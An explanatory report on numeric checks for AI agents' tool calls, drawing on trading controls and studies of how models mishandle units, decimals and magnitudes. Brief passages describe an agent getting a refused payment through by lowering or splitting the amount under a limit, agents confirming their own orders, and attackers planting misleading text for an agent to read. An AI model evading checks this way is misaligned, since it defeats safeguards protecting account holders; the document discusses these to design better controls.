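# Numeric checks on AI agents' tool calls and the lessons of trading controls

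## Tool calls, trading orders and the checks that precede them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is such a model joined to software that acts on what the model writes, for example by looking up a balance, sending an email, issuing a refund or placing an order for shares. The software returns the outcome to the model, which chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task is done. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies of agents for financial markets, describes the same cycle, in which an agent reads market information, reasons, trades and learns from the result. Many of these steps include a number that determines how much money leaves an account or how many shares are traded. The software can process that number even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

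Securities markets have dealt with the same fault in human traders for decades. Typing an extra zero in an order is known as a fat-finger error, and firms and exchanges use size limits, price ranges, warnings and emergency stops to catch such errors before they reach the market. The more closely an agent's action resembles a trading order, the more of these controls its developer can borrow.

### The path of a tool call

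An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests in which the model names a function and supplies values for it, called arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools, the model replies with a tool call, the application runs code using the arguments, the application sends back the result, and the model writes its answer or makes another call. The model executes nothing itself, so any check on the numbers in a call has to happen after the model makes the call and before the application runs the code.

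Suppose a company's agent has to pay a printer's invoice for $480.00. In the message format of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the core of the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Harbour Print",
      "amount": 48000,
      "currency": "USD"
    }
  }
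}
```

The call is correct if the payment tool takes amounts in cents, but it sends the printer $48,000 if the tool takes them in dollars. The call itself doesn't show which unit the tool uses.

The faulty payment is first checked against the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts, with their types and any stated bounds. A schema for this tool would probably require a number for the amount and a recognised code for the currency. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere reliably to the schema, and recommends that developers always switch it on. The faulty payment satisfies the schema. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which describes an agent that assembles trading strategies through typed calls of this kind, notes that such techniques enforce only syntactic validity, meaning that the output parses and the types match.

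In addition to the schema, a developer can add a pre-execution check, which is ordinary code outside the model that examines the values before the call takes effect. The Model Context Protocol requires servers that offer tools to validate all inputs and limit the rate of calls. It recommends that the user-side application display the inputs and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The tool's developer still has to decide whether a value such as $48,000 for a printer is plausible.

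*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a fuller set of checks for an agent that trades on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on the outcome of events. A separate module tests every proposed order against five fixed constraints, including caps on the value of a single trade and on the total value of open positions. The designers kept these tests out of the prompt (the model's written instructions) because earlier research had found risk guidance in prompts unreliable.

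### The path of a trading order

A trading order usually goes through more stages than a tool call. A trader enters the security, the direction, the quantity and perhaps a price limit on a screen. Software run by the firm or a broker checks the order and sends it on, often through an algorithm that splits large orders into smaller ones. The exchange runs its own checks and then matches the order with one from the other side of the market.

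The trader, broker and exchange may each apply the same check to an order, for different reasons. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade body FIA, gives the example of a maximum order size. The trader uses it to stay within a chosen risk tolerance, the broker to keep a customer within limits set in an earlier review, and the exchange to block orders large enough to distort prices.

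A transaction at Citigroup's London securities firm in May 2018 followed this path. Britain's regulator of banks and large investment firms, the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes it in the *Final Notice* (2024) that fined the firm £33.88 million for weaknesses in its trading controls between 2018 and 2022. A client wanted to move a holding of 3,516,027 shares from a competing bank, which required the firm to buy and sell that number of shares at the same closing price. A trader entered the transaction in the order management system, which passed it to an algorithm. The algorithm did not check the value of orders against the exchange's limits, and it sent the order without splitting it. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a €20 million limit for a single order.

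Staff then split the purchase in two and resent it. Only the first part, 2,000,000 shares, reached the closing auction in time, and nobody had noticed that the exchange had also refused the matching sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The loss arose from how staff handled the refusals, not from a mistyped number or a failure of the exchange's limit. Handling refusals is also a weak point for agents.

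Suppose a trader wants to buy 200 shares at $25 each. The order's notional value, its price times its quantity, is $5,000. The trader's firm has set a soft block at $20,000, a hard block at $100,000 and a running limit of $150,000 a day.

With one extra zero, the order becomes 2,000 shares, worth $50,000, and triggers the soft block, a warning that the trader can override. With two extra zeros, it becomes 20,000 shares, worth $500,000, and triggers the hard block, which the trader can't override. The running limit applies to the day's total. A faulty program that repeatedly sent the correct $5,000 order would never trigger either block, but its thirty-first order would take the total past $150,000, and the firm's system would refuse it.

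The Prudential Regulation Authority also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks by whether the individual trader can override them. It calls a hard block on total notional value the primary preventive control for fat-finger errors in the size of a basket (a group of shares traded together). Notional value is a good quantity to cap because an inflated price and an inflated quantity both raise it. But a cap doesn't catch errors that lower the value, such as an order for 20 shares instead of 200.

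### Where the comparison holds

With both tool calls and trading orders, a person or program produces a number quickly, software acts on it without further review, and the result is often hard to undo. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain that brokers must apply their checks to both typed and computer-generated orders, and warn that errors in automated processes can rapidly compound. FIA intends its recommended controls to cover artificial intelligence as well as older technology.

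Some brokers already let AI agents place orders through tool calls. One is tastytrade, which warns that under the default settings of its *MCP Server*, every order moves real money "immediately and irreversibly". The software checks order quantities against the account's size limits and caps an order's effect on the customer's buying power at $50,000, unless the customer changes that figure.

Robinhood (2026) announced trading and card payments by agents in May 2026, with spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), by July the company had reported nearly 100,000 agent trading accounts holding more than $100 million, an average of roughly $1,000 each. An order a hundred times too large would normally fail for lack of funds in an account that size, so the balance partly serves as a hard block.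 A company's main payment account does not limit oversized payments in this way.

Duplicate submissions are also a risk for both trading orders and tool calls. When a connection fails halfway through an order, the sender may not know whether the order went in. tastytrade's *Get started* tells developers that the company's system does not remove duplicate orders, and advises them to attach a unique identifier to each order and look for it before resubmitting. A payment tool without such a precaution can make the same payment twice, even if the amount is correct.

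### Where the comparison fails

An order for a listed share can be checked against independent market figures, such as a recent price and the average daily volume. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for having no hard blocks based on either comparison. Most tools have no equivalent figures for checking, say, the size of a customer's refund or the number of records to delete. The developer has to find a substitute, such as the original payment or the customer's past amounts, and fetch it without going through the agent. If the agent misread an invoice, a check against its own summary of that invoice will not catch the mistake.

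When the exchange rejected Citigroup's order, the notice went to a desk of people, whereas a tool's rejection of a call generally goes back to the model. The Model Context Protocol recommends returning errors such as an out-of-range value to the model so that it can retry with adjusted arguments, which may take seconds. The strategy-building agent in *What survives honest evaluation?* relies on the same mechanism to repair invalid calls.

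For a date in the wrong format, that is plainly the best outcome. An amount that a check has refused as too large is a harder case. The model may reread the invoice and fix the error. It may also get the call through without fixing the error, by lowering the amount until the check accepts it or by splitting the payment into parts that each fit under the limit, much as Citigroup's staff split their order.

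The most serious difference is probably who answers a warning. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, commends firms that make staff record their reasons for releasing an order caught by a soft block and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. The SEC's staff add that the broker's financial controls must stay under the direct and exclusive control of the broker, not the customer. Both measures separate whoever places an order from whoever judges it.

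With an agent, the same party can easily both place an order and confirm it. The tastytrade server requires a trial run before each new or changed order. The trial run issues a single-use confirmation token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for the exact arguments tested, so an agent cannot test an order for one share and then submit one for a thousand. But Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, point out that the same agent obtains and redeems the token. The token therefore shows only that the two calls match, and an agent that has confused hundreds with thousands will presumably do so in both.

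Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings to the agent, and another that places the order. If the customer has told the agent to act without asking, trades can go through without human confirmation. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems and found that 17 could execute trades with no mandatory human step. They worked from public documentation and code, so they did not measure how many customers trade this way.

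OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, code supplies the order number to a refund tool. The same advice could extend to amounts. A tool that refunds an order in full can read the sum from the payment record, so the model doesn't have to supply it and can't get it wrong. A trading desk lacks this option for quantity, because the trader has to decide how much to trade.

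### Honest mistakes, attacks and bad judgement

A harmful number can reach a tool for different reasons, and the subject here is honest mistakes, where nobody wanted the figure that was sent. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports one such case, in which a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

Manipulation by an attacker is a separate problem from accidental error. Wang and Saxena assume an adversary who knows the system's documented limits and plants misleading text where the agent will read it. Such an adversary can aim for an order that stays just inside those limits. Fairly crude limits can catch an accidental error of a factor of a hundred, because the resulting order will usually be far outside the ordinary range. Good performance against accidental errors is therefore not evidence that a check will stop an attack.

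Numeric checks also do not test judgement. An agent that decides to buy 200 shares of a failing company, and buys exactly 200, has made no numeric error, and a size limit should let the order pass. Zhu and Cai treat access to tools, delegated authority and investment skill as separate variables. They argue that controls should depend on the agent's authority, because once an agent can place orders it creates financial exposure immediately, however good or bad its forecasts are. They list suitable controls, including maximum notional values, price collars, human approval above a threshold and a kill switch that the model cannot control.

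Those four represent the main types of trading control. Size controls cap the amount of one action or the total of many. Bands compare a value with an independent reference and refuse it, or pause activity, when the two differ too much. Confirmation holds a doubtful action until someone authorized to release it has looked at the number. Stops block all further actions from a source that has gone wrong and cancel any that are still pending.

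## How language models get magnitudes, units and decimals wrong

A magnitude error is a value that is wrong by a large factor, often an exact power of ten. A unit error is a value that is correct in one unit but that the receiving software reads in another. One mistake can be both, as when a tool that takes dollars receives the printer's $480 invoice as 48000, the amount in cents.

To fill in an amount, a model has to read it in a message or document, often convert it, and write the result into the tool call. People make mistakes at the same steps, often for the same reasons, but one cause, the way models take in digits, is unique to models.

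### Digits and text tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into short chunks called tokens before the model processes it. These are unrelated to the crypto tokens discussed below. The cuts can obscure place value, which determines whether a 4 means four hundred or four thousand.

*IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a model, describes the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and leaves any remaining one or two at the end. The numbers 480, 4800, 48000 and 480000 therefore all begin with the token 480, followed by nothing, 0, 00 or 000 respectively. To work out the value of the 4, the model has to consider the length of the whole number, which is harder to learn than a fixed position.

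Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas grouped the digits from the right, because the commas made the tokens line up with the thousands. Without commas, the models' errors followed regular patterns.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for such patterns in later models by asking them to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and many wrong answers came from misalignment, in which the model adds one number as if its digits were shifted by a few places. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, more than eight times the correct answer.

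The size of the misalignment matched how each model's tokenizer groups digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned numbers by three digits, while the Gemini models, which use a separate token for each digit, most often misaligned them by one. GPT-5, whose tokenizer also groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

These results probably overstate the danger for most agents. An agent that copies $480 from an invoice does no arithmetic, and everyday amounts are short. An agent can also use code for calculations. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with a tool for running code, and that its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer. A model can still miscopy an amount in any tool call where it writes the amount itself.

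The accuracy of a model's arithmetic also depends heavily on how much it reasons before it answers. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. A developer who picks a low setting to save time or money may get much less accurate arithmetic.

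### Decimal marks, grouping and number words

German groups thousands with a point and marks decimals with a comma, so 1.234 usually means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in German but a little more than one in English. An agent that reads a German invoice for 1.234 euros as if it were in English pays €1.23, about a thousandth of what it owes. The opposite mistake turns an English order for 1.234 kilograms into one for 1,234 kilograms.

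Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats from around the world. Models did best with the English format and worst with the one that swaps its commas and periods, as in 922.436,38. In a regression on the results, the swapped format has a coefficient of −2.26, which means the odds of a right answer were about a tenth (e to the power −2.26) of the odds in the English format, other things being equal. A model that got 95% right in the English format would get about 66% right in the swapped one.

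Much of the models' difficulty was in writing unfamiliar number formats. Most models largely handled unfamiliar separators in the question when they could answer in any format. They did worse when they had to answer in the question's format, but adding two solved examples to the prompt then raised accuracy by 20% to 60%.

The test may still understate how hard it is to read a single amount. In a problem such as 922.436,38 plus 4.359, the first number shows that the period in the second separates thousands. If an invoice contains only the figure 1.234, the agent has to infer the format from the language, the country or the usual price of the goods.

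Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did poorly on all the formatted problems. It was also the only one of the four large models with a separate token for each digit. Across all the models, Reddy and colleagues found lower accuracy where numbers took more tokens per digit. These results seem to conflict with a survey by Ni (2026), *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, which recommends single-digit or fixed-length tokens as the most direct way to fix misread numbers. Neither work settles how tokenization affects accuracy, since the models differ in many ways besides their tokenizers.

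In India, writers group the last three digits together and the rest in twos, so 922,436.38 becomes 9,22,436.38. In the regression, this grouping cut the odds of a right answer to about a quarter. Indian writers also count large sums in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The test did not include these words, but a model that treats 1.5 crore as 1.5 million makes the amount ten times too small.

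Japanese and Chinese count in units of ten thousand, which both languages write as 万, so 350万 yen is 3,500,000 yen. A model that reads 万 as a thousand gets 350,000 yen, and one that reads it as a million gets 350,000,000 yen.

Reddy and colleagues also put their problems into 20 other scripts, and the accuracy of the four large models fell by 66% to 87% on average. Chinese numerals, which the test spelled out with characters such as 万, had the largest penalty of the 15 scripts in the regression. Accuracy improved most when the prompt listed the value of each character. The Chinese list printed in the paper wrongly gives the value of 亿 as 100000 instead of 100 million.

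The same four models got between 77% and 92% right when they only had to rewrite a numeral in standard digits. An agent will therefore probably do better if it converts an unfamiliar numeral to standard digits before calculating with it.

### Percentages, fractions and basis points

A rate of 5% can be written as 5, 0.05 or 500 in a tool call, depending on whether the tool takes percentages, fractions or basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Suppose an agent means to give a 5% discount, or $24, on a $480 invoice. If it sends 5, a tool that takes fractions will apply a discount of 500%, or $2,400, and a tool that takes basis points will apply a discount of 24 cents.

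Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested whether models give the same answer when a problem states the same quantity in another notation. A program generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers, then rewrote their quantities to make 8,600 prompts. For example, it rewrote 0.5 as 1/2, 8230 as 8.23 × 10³, 25% as 0.25, 12 as twelve, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. The five systems tested, all with freely downloadable weights, were a smaller Qwen3.5 model, a larger Qwen3.5 model at two levels of compression, GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral Small 4.

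Switching between percentages and decimals made little difference, and no system lost more than 1.4 percentage points. Fractions were harder. The Qwen systems lost 6 to 8 points on them, and Mistral Small 4 lost about 9. But these problems always wrote percentages with a percent sign. They did not test whether a system can choose between 5, 0.05 and 500 for a field that may not state its unit, as the discount example requires, and they did not cover basis points.

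Atta-Duncan's first scoring program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, which has the same value. It scored Mistral Small 4 at 0.5% on the scientific-notation problems, while a second program that accepted both forms scored it at 99.6%. A payment tool with the first program's rules would have produced hundreds of false blocks (refusals of correct actions).

### Unit conversion

Another part of the test gave quantities in a smaller unit and required the answer in the original one. The Qwen systems and GPT-OSS-20B got between 97.1% and 99.9% of these problems right. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% in the original units to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

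One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. An agent that totals an invoice in cents and puts the result in a dollar field makes the same mistake.

Nearly all the errors came from two of the four types of problem in this part. Mistral Small 4 got 44.3% right when multiplying a length, as with the boards, and 61.0% when taking a fraction of a container's capacity, but 98.0% when adding two volumes. The overall figure of 69.9% therefore depends on the mix of problems and is not a measure of the model's general accuracy.

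Mistral Small 4 also gave much shorter responses to these problems, with a median of 11 tokens against 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems, although all of them ran with reasoning switched off. It often seems to have skipped the conversion, but Atta-Duncan cautions that the cause cannot be determined from the responses.

A model that correctly compares quantities in different units may not have converted them exactly. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. A mixture of two rough cues, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, fitted the answers better than exact conversion to a common unit did. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close.

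An agent told to keep payments under $500 has to make this kind of comparison when an invoice is in cents. An invoice for 48,000 cents is $480, only 4% below the limit, but the bare number is far above 500. Code that converts the amount before comparing it does not have this weakness.

Default units in software libraries and tools also cause mistakes. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), agents wrote code for a contest in planning spacecraft trajectories, and they repeatedly mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds. They often combined values in the problem's units with values in an outside library's default units without converting them. A tool call carries the same risk if the unit of an amount appears only in the tool's documentation, or nowhere.

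### Base units in crypto transfers

Cryptocurrency software stores amounts as whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, called the base unit. The base unit of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, is the wei, and one ether is 10¹⁸ wei. Every other token on the network has its own number of decimal places. Many use 18, but USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, uses 6.

USDC has six decimal places, so a transfer of 1,000 USDC is 1,000,000,000 base units. An agent that assumed 18 decimal places would write 10²¹, a trillion times too much, and the transfer would fail for lack of funds. If the agent assumed six decimal places for a token that has 18, the transfer would go through and pay a trillionth of the right amount.

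In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models prepare Ethereum transactions. They collected 29,921 single transactions and 1,575 sequences from 300 days of real activity. For each transaction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a request that a user might have made, and 16 models had to produce the transaction from that request.

One request was to transfer 4.399312393802940721 LPT, the token of the Livepeer network. LPT has 18 decimal places, so the conversion is:

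4.399312393802940721 × 10¹⁸ = 4,399,312,393,802,940,721

Because the request gives all 18 decimals, the model only has to remove the decimal point. If it said only 4.4 LPT, the model would have to write 44 followed by 17 zeros, and one zero too many or too few would change the payment by a factor of ten. The reference answer stores the amount as text, which is prudent because many programs hold numbers in a format that can round whole numbers above about nine quadrillion (16 digits).

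For another request, Llama 3.1 8B skipped the conversion and put 0.015874411512787778 in a whole-number field where the correct value was 15,874,411,512,787,778. Software that encodes the transaction rejects decimals in such a field, so this error would do no harm, but the software would accept a whole number with a missing zero.

Pan and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For an exact match, a transaction had to have every value right, with some leeway on the name of the contract (the program on the network that carries out the transaction). The researchers also ran the single transactions on a copy of the network and counted a result as right if the changes in balances came within 1% of the original. Each model took the test once without help and once with three similar past transactions in its prompt. These are the results for five of the 16 models on single transactions:

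| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, with examples | Right result, no examples | Right result, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 41% | 47% | 71% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 19% | 21% | 49% |
| Ministral 14B | 0% | 25% | 19% | 52% |

Across all 16 models, exact matches ranged from 0% to 6% without examples and from 19% to 42% with them. The share of transactions with the right result ranged from 19% to 62% without examples and from 49% to 71% with them.

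The transactions that ran but had the wrong result are the most worrying, because nothing on the network stopped them. Without examples, 61.8% of GPT 5.2's transactions ran and 54.1% had the right result, so about one in eight of those that ran had the wrong result. With examples, about one in sixteen did. These scores combine wrong numbers with wrong contracts, functions and addresses, so they do not measure the rate of numeric errors.

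The scores could be too low or too high. The exact-match score can penalise a model for not matching details that the user never gave. For instance, one request to swap tokens mentions no deadline, but the reference answer contains one that is precise to the second. The scores with examples may be too high, because the researchers chose the examples largely by whether they used the right contract and function. A live agent may not know these in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the requests, also had the highest exact-match score with examples. All 16 models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may well do better.

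### Rounding and dropped digits

One sequence in Pan and colleagues' test included a transfer of 15,107,747.49 SPELL, another token with 18 decimal places. The correct conversion is 1,510,774,749 followed by 16 zeros. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 15,107,747 followed by 18 zeros, dropping the .49.

The loss here is less than half a token in 15 million, well within the execution test's 1% tolerance. Dropping the decimals would matter much more in a small transfer of a valuable currency. For example, a transfer of 1.9 ether would become 1 ether, little more than half the intended amount.

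The example also shows how strict the exact-match score is. The original transaction was for 15,107,747.493136224938278790 SPELL, but the request gave only two decimals, so a model that converted the user's figure perfectly would still have failed.

Rounding can also vary from one run to the next. Atta-Duncan reran ten prompts with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and one of Mistral Small 4's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925. This difference is harmless in most payments, but it can cause a duplicate check that compares exact amounts to miss a repeated payment.

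### Agreement between answers

A developer could try to catch these errors by asking the model more than once and holding the call if the answers differ. Atta-Duncan compared two ways of doing this on 120 of the word problems. One gave the model the same problem in three notations, and the other gave it the problem in three wordings with the numbers unchanged. With both methods, whenever all three answers agreed, they were right.

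Changing the notation caused far more needless stops than changing the wording and was no better at revealing errors. In 1,200 trials of each method, answers disagreed 122 times across the three notations and 15 times across the three wordings. In 121 of the 122 notation disagreements, the majority answer or the fallback was right anyway. However, errors were so rare on these problems that the test could hardly have shown an advantage for either method.

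Another weakness of asking several different models is that they may share the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimation questions, counting an answer as a success if it was within the right order of magnitude. On one set of questions, the models' individual success rates ranged from 12% to 34%, and every model overestimated on average.

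Pooling all 15 models did not shrink the bias at all. If their biases had been independent, it would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. These error rates do not carry over to reading an amount off an invoice, which is a much easier task. But a developer who asks a panel of small models whether $48,000 is a plausible bill from a printer is asking for the same kind of estimate.

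### Newer models and repeated success

Ni tested more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, on basic operations such as comparing numbers, converting between formats, rounding and arithmetic. Between 76.6% and 92.5% of their answers were exactly right for numbers of ordinary length, and between 40.2% and 85.0% for longer ones. More reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on the longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered its score on ordinary-length numbers from 92.5% to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens.

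Some of Ni's other figures may be unreliable. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 got only 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems right, which is surprisingly low for a model that did so well on the basic operations. The scoring may partly explain the low result, as it did with scientific notation in Atta-Duncan's test.

An agent that pays a thousand invoices has to get every one right, and most benchmarks do not measure that kind of reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant and every repeated run. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best of them,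 GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on this stricter measure.

Those figures are not error rates for payments, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, only 12 of the 544 questions are in its general arithmetic category, and none involves a tool call. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason to take particular care with agents that read amounts from scanned invoices or screenshots.

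### Error rates in deployed agents

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often deployed agents put a wrong number in a tool call. The tests above use invented problems, or requests that a model wrote from past transactions. They also contain too few cases to detect rare errors. An agent that made one such error in 10,000 calls could easily get through a test of 8,600 prompts without making any. If it made 1,000 payments a day, it would send a wrong amount about every ten days.

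*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in records of agents working together. It puts errors in arithmetic, precision, rounding, units and number formatting into a single category, so a count of that category would not show how many involved the wrong unit.

In an experiment reported in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that still satisfied the schema, and compared the outcome with an unaltered run. In 286 cases, the change turned a correct run into a wrong one. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

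Agents seldom noticed and corrected the odd result. Some models seemed unaffected by the change, but mainly because they often made no working tool call at all. The researchers planted the errors, and not all the altered arguments were numbers, so the experiment does not show how often such errors arise. It does suggest that developers should not rely on an agent to notice a wrong amount after the tool has accepted it.

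## What tool schemas check and how they can carry units

A tool's schema is often the only check on a number before code acts on it. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a language for describing structured data such as the payment call shown earlier. A schema can reject many malformed calls, but an amount in the wrong unit usually passes because the same number would be reasonable for some other payment.

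### Types, lists and bounds

A schema for a payment tool that takes dollars might contain these rules:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": {
      "type": "number",
      "minimum": 0.01,
      "maximum": 10000,
      "multipleOf": 0.01
    },
    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"] }
  },
  "required": ["amount", "currency"]
}
```

*JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), defines the keywords exactly. `type` fixes the kind of value, `enum` lists the permitted values, `minimum` and `maximum` set inclusive limits, and `multipleOf` requires a whole multiple of a given number. In the examples in JSON Schema's *Numeric types*, a `multipleOf` of 0.01 allows 4.02 but not 4.021, and a number in quotation marks fails because it is text.

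Suppose an agent has to refund $42 and writes 4200, which would be correct if the tool took cents. The tool takes dollars, and its schema accepts any multiple of 0.01 between 0.01 and 10,000, so the value passes and the customer receives $4,200.

The $10,000 maximum does stop this error when the true amount is above $100, because writing cents in a dollar field multiplies the amount by 100. It would stop the printer's $480 invoice, which becomes $48,000, but not the $42 refund, which becomes $4,200. A maximum low enough to stop that refund would also block genuine payments of $4,200.

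Minimum and maximum bounds catch every hundredfold error, in either direction, if the maximum is less than 100 times the minimum. A tool that only refunds tickets costing $20 to $60 easily meets this condition, but a general payment tool does not. *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, an essay on tianpan.co, argues that bounds rarely help because the legitimate values of a dollar field and a cents field overlap almost entirely, which is too pessimistic for tools with a narrow range.

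Minimums catch some errors in the other direction. The payment company Stripe takes dollar charges in cents and refuses charges under 50 cents for accounts that settle in dollars, according to its *Supported currencies* page. An agent that wrote 42 for a $42 charge would get an error, but one that wrote 480 for a $480 charge would charge the customer $4.80.

A bound can also catch one unit error and miss another in the same field. In an example from the IETF draft, a discount in percent must be above 0 and at most 100. For the 5% discount discussed earlier, this range rejects 500 (the value in basis points) but accepts 0.05 (the value as a fraction), which would be read as 0.05%, a hundredth of the intended discount.

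### Strict modes and numeric bounds

Some model providers use constrained decoding to enforce schemas while the model writes. At each step, software rules out any token that would break the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, this guarantees that every required field is present and every field has the right type. Anthropic's example is a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers, where the model might otherwise write "two".

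Strict mode's guarantee doesn't cover numeric bounds. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove `minimum` and `maximum` from the schema and add them to the field's written description. Some then check the finished answer against the original schema. AWS also lists `minimum`, `maximum` and `multipleOf` as unsupported in structured output. A developer who declares a maximum of $10,000 and relies on strict mode alone may have no enforced maximum, so the tool's own code should check the bounds.

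Constrained decoding is still useful. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 395 tasks in which models wrote calls to Asana, Slack and two Google services. Constraints derived from each service's published specification eliminated illegal arguments. Correct calls rose by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained. But the technique can enforce only the rules that a specification declares in machine-readable form, and most specifications declare few of them.

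### Constraints in public APIs

Many agent tools are thin wrappers around an API, the interface through which one program calls another. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% had any constraint that software could check: 7.5% had a list of permitted values, 6.6% a pattern or format, and 1.1% numeric bounds. The audit did not count numeric parameters separately, so the share of numbers with bounds must be higher than 1.1%. Another 0.5% had a bound only in the written description, where no validator can enforce it.

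The researchers then sent wrong values to live services from 27 vendors. For each parameter, they compared the results of calls with no value, a valid value, and a slightly wrong value, such as a synonym. If the wrong value gave the same results as no value, the server had ignored it without warning.

Wrong values produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a checkable constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently where the constraint was only in prose. One people-search service expected company sizes in the form "51,200", meaning 51 to 200 employees, and a search in that form found 28,417 people. When the researchers wrote "51-200" instead, the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884.

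Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor, so the perfect score mainly confirms that a validator enforces what a schema declares, as any competent validator would. The audit of public descriptions did not depend on Monid.

Li and colleagues also gave 12 models ordinary search tasks. One field accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. The models chose an unaccepted name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the schema as an `enum`, the models did so in none of 89 attempts.

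Most of these tests concerned vocabularies, and all used services that only look up data, so any conclusion about payment amounts is an inference. A validator enforces a maximum as reliably as a list of allowed values. But a list of departments contains only valid names, so it guides the model to a valid name and lets the validator reject an invalid one. A maximum of $10,000 wouldn't guide the model to the right refund amount or catch a $42 refund entered as $4,200.

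### Schemas compared with written instructions

A schema can also change which calls a model makes, because the model reads it. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same tools with three kinds of documentation: prose, a JSON schema with the same information, and the schema plus error messages that identified the faulty field. The model had to diagnose software faults from logs, measurements and code. These are the average numbers of calls per run:

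| Documentation | Invalid calls | Valid but unproductive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.93 |
| Schema | 3.72 | 3.03 |
| Schema with detailed errors | 3.72 | 3.03 |

The schema cut invalid calls by about a third, but valid calls that did nothing for the task more than tripled. The total of the two rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75, so the schema mostly replaced one kind of failure with the other. The detailed error messages made no difference.

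The test used only one very small model, with half a billion parameters, and it solved none of the tasks under any condition. Stronger models may well make better use of error messages. The unproductive calls were also things like irrelevant searches, not wrong amounts. Still, a fall in schema errors after a redesign doesn't show that the remaining calls are right.

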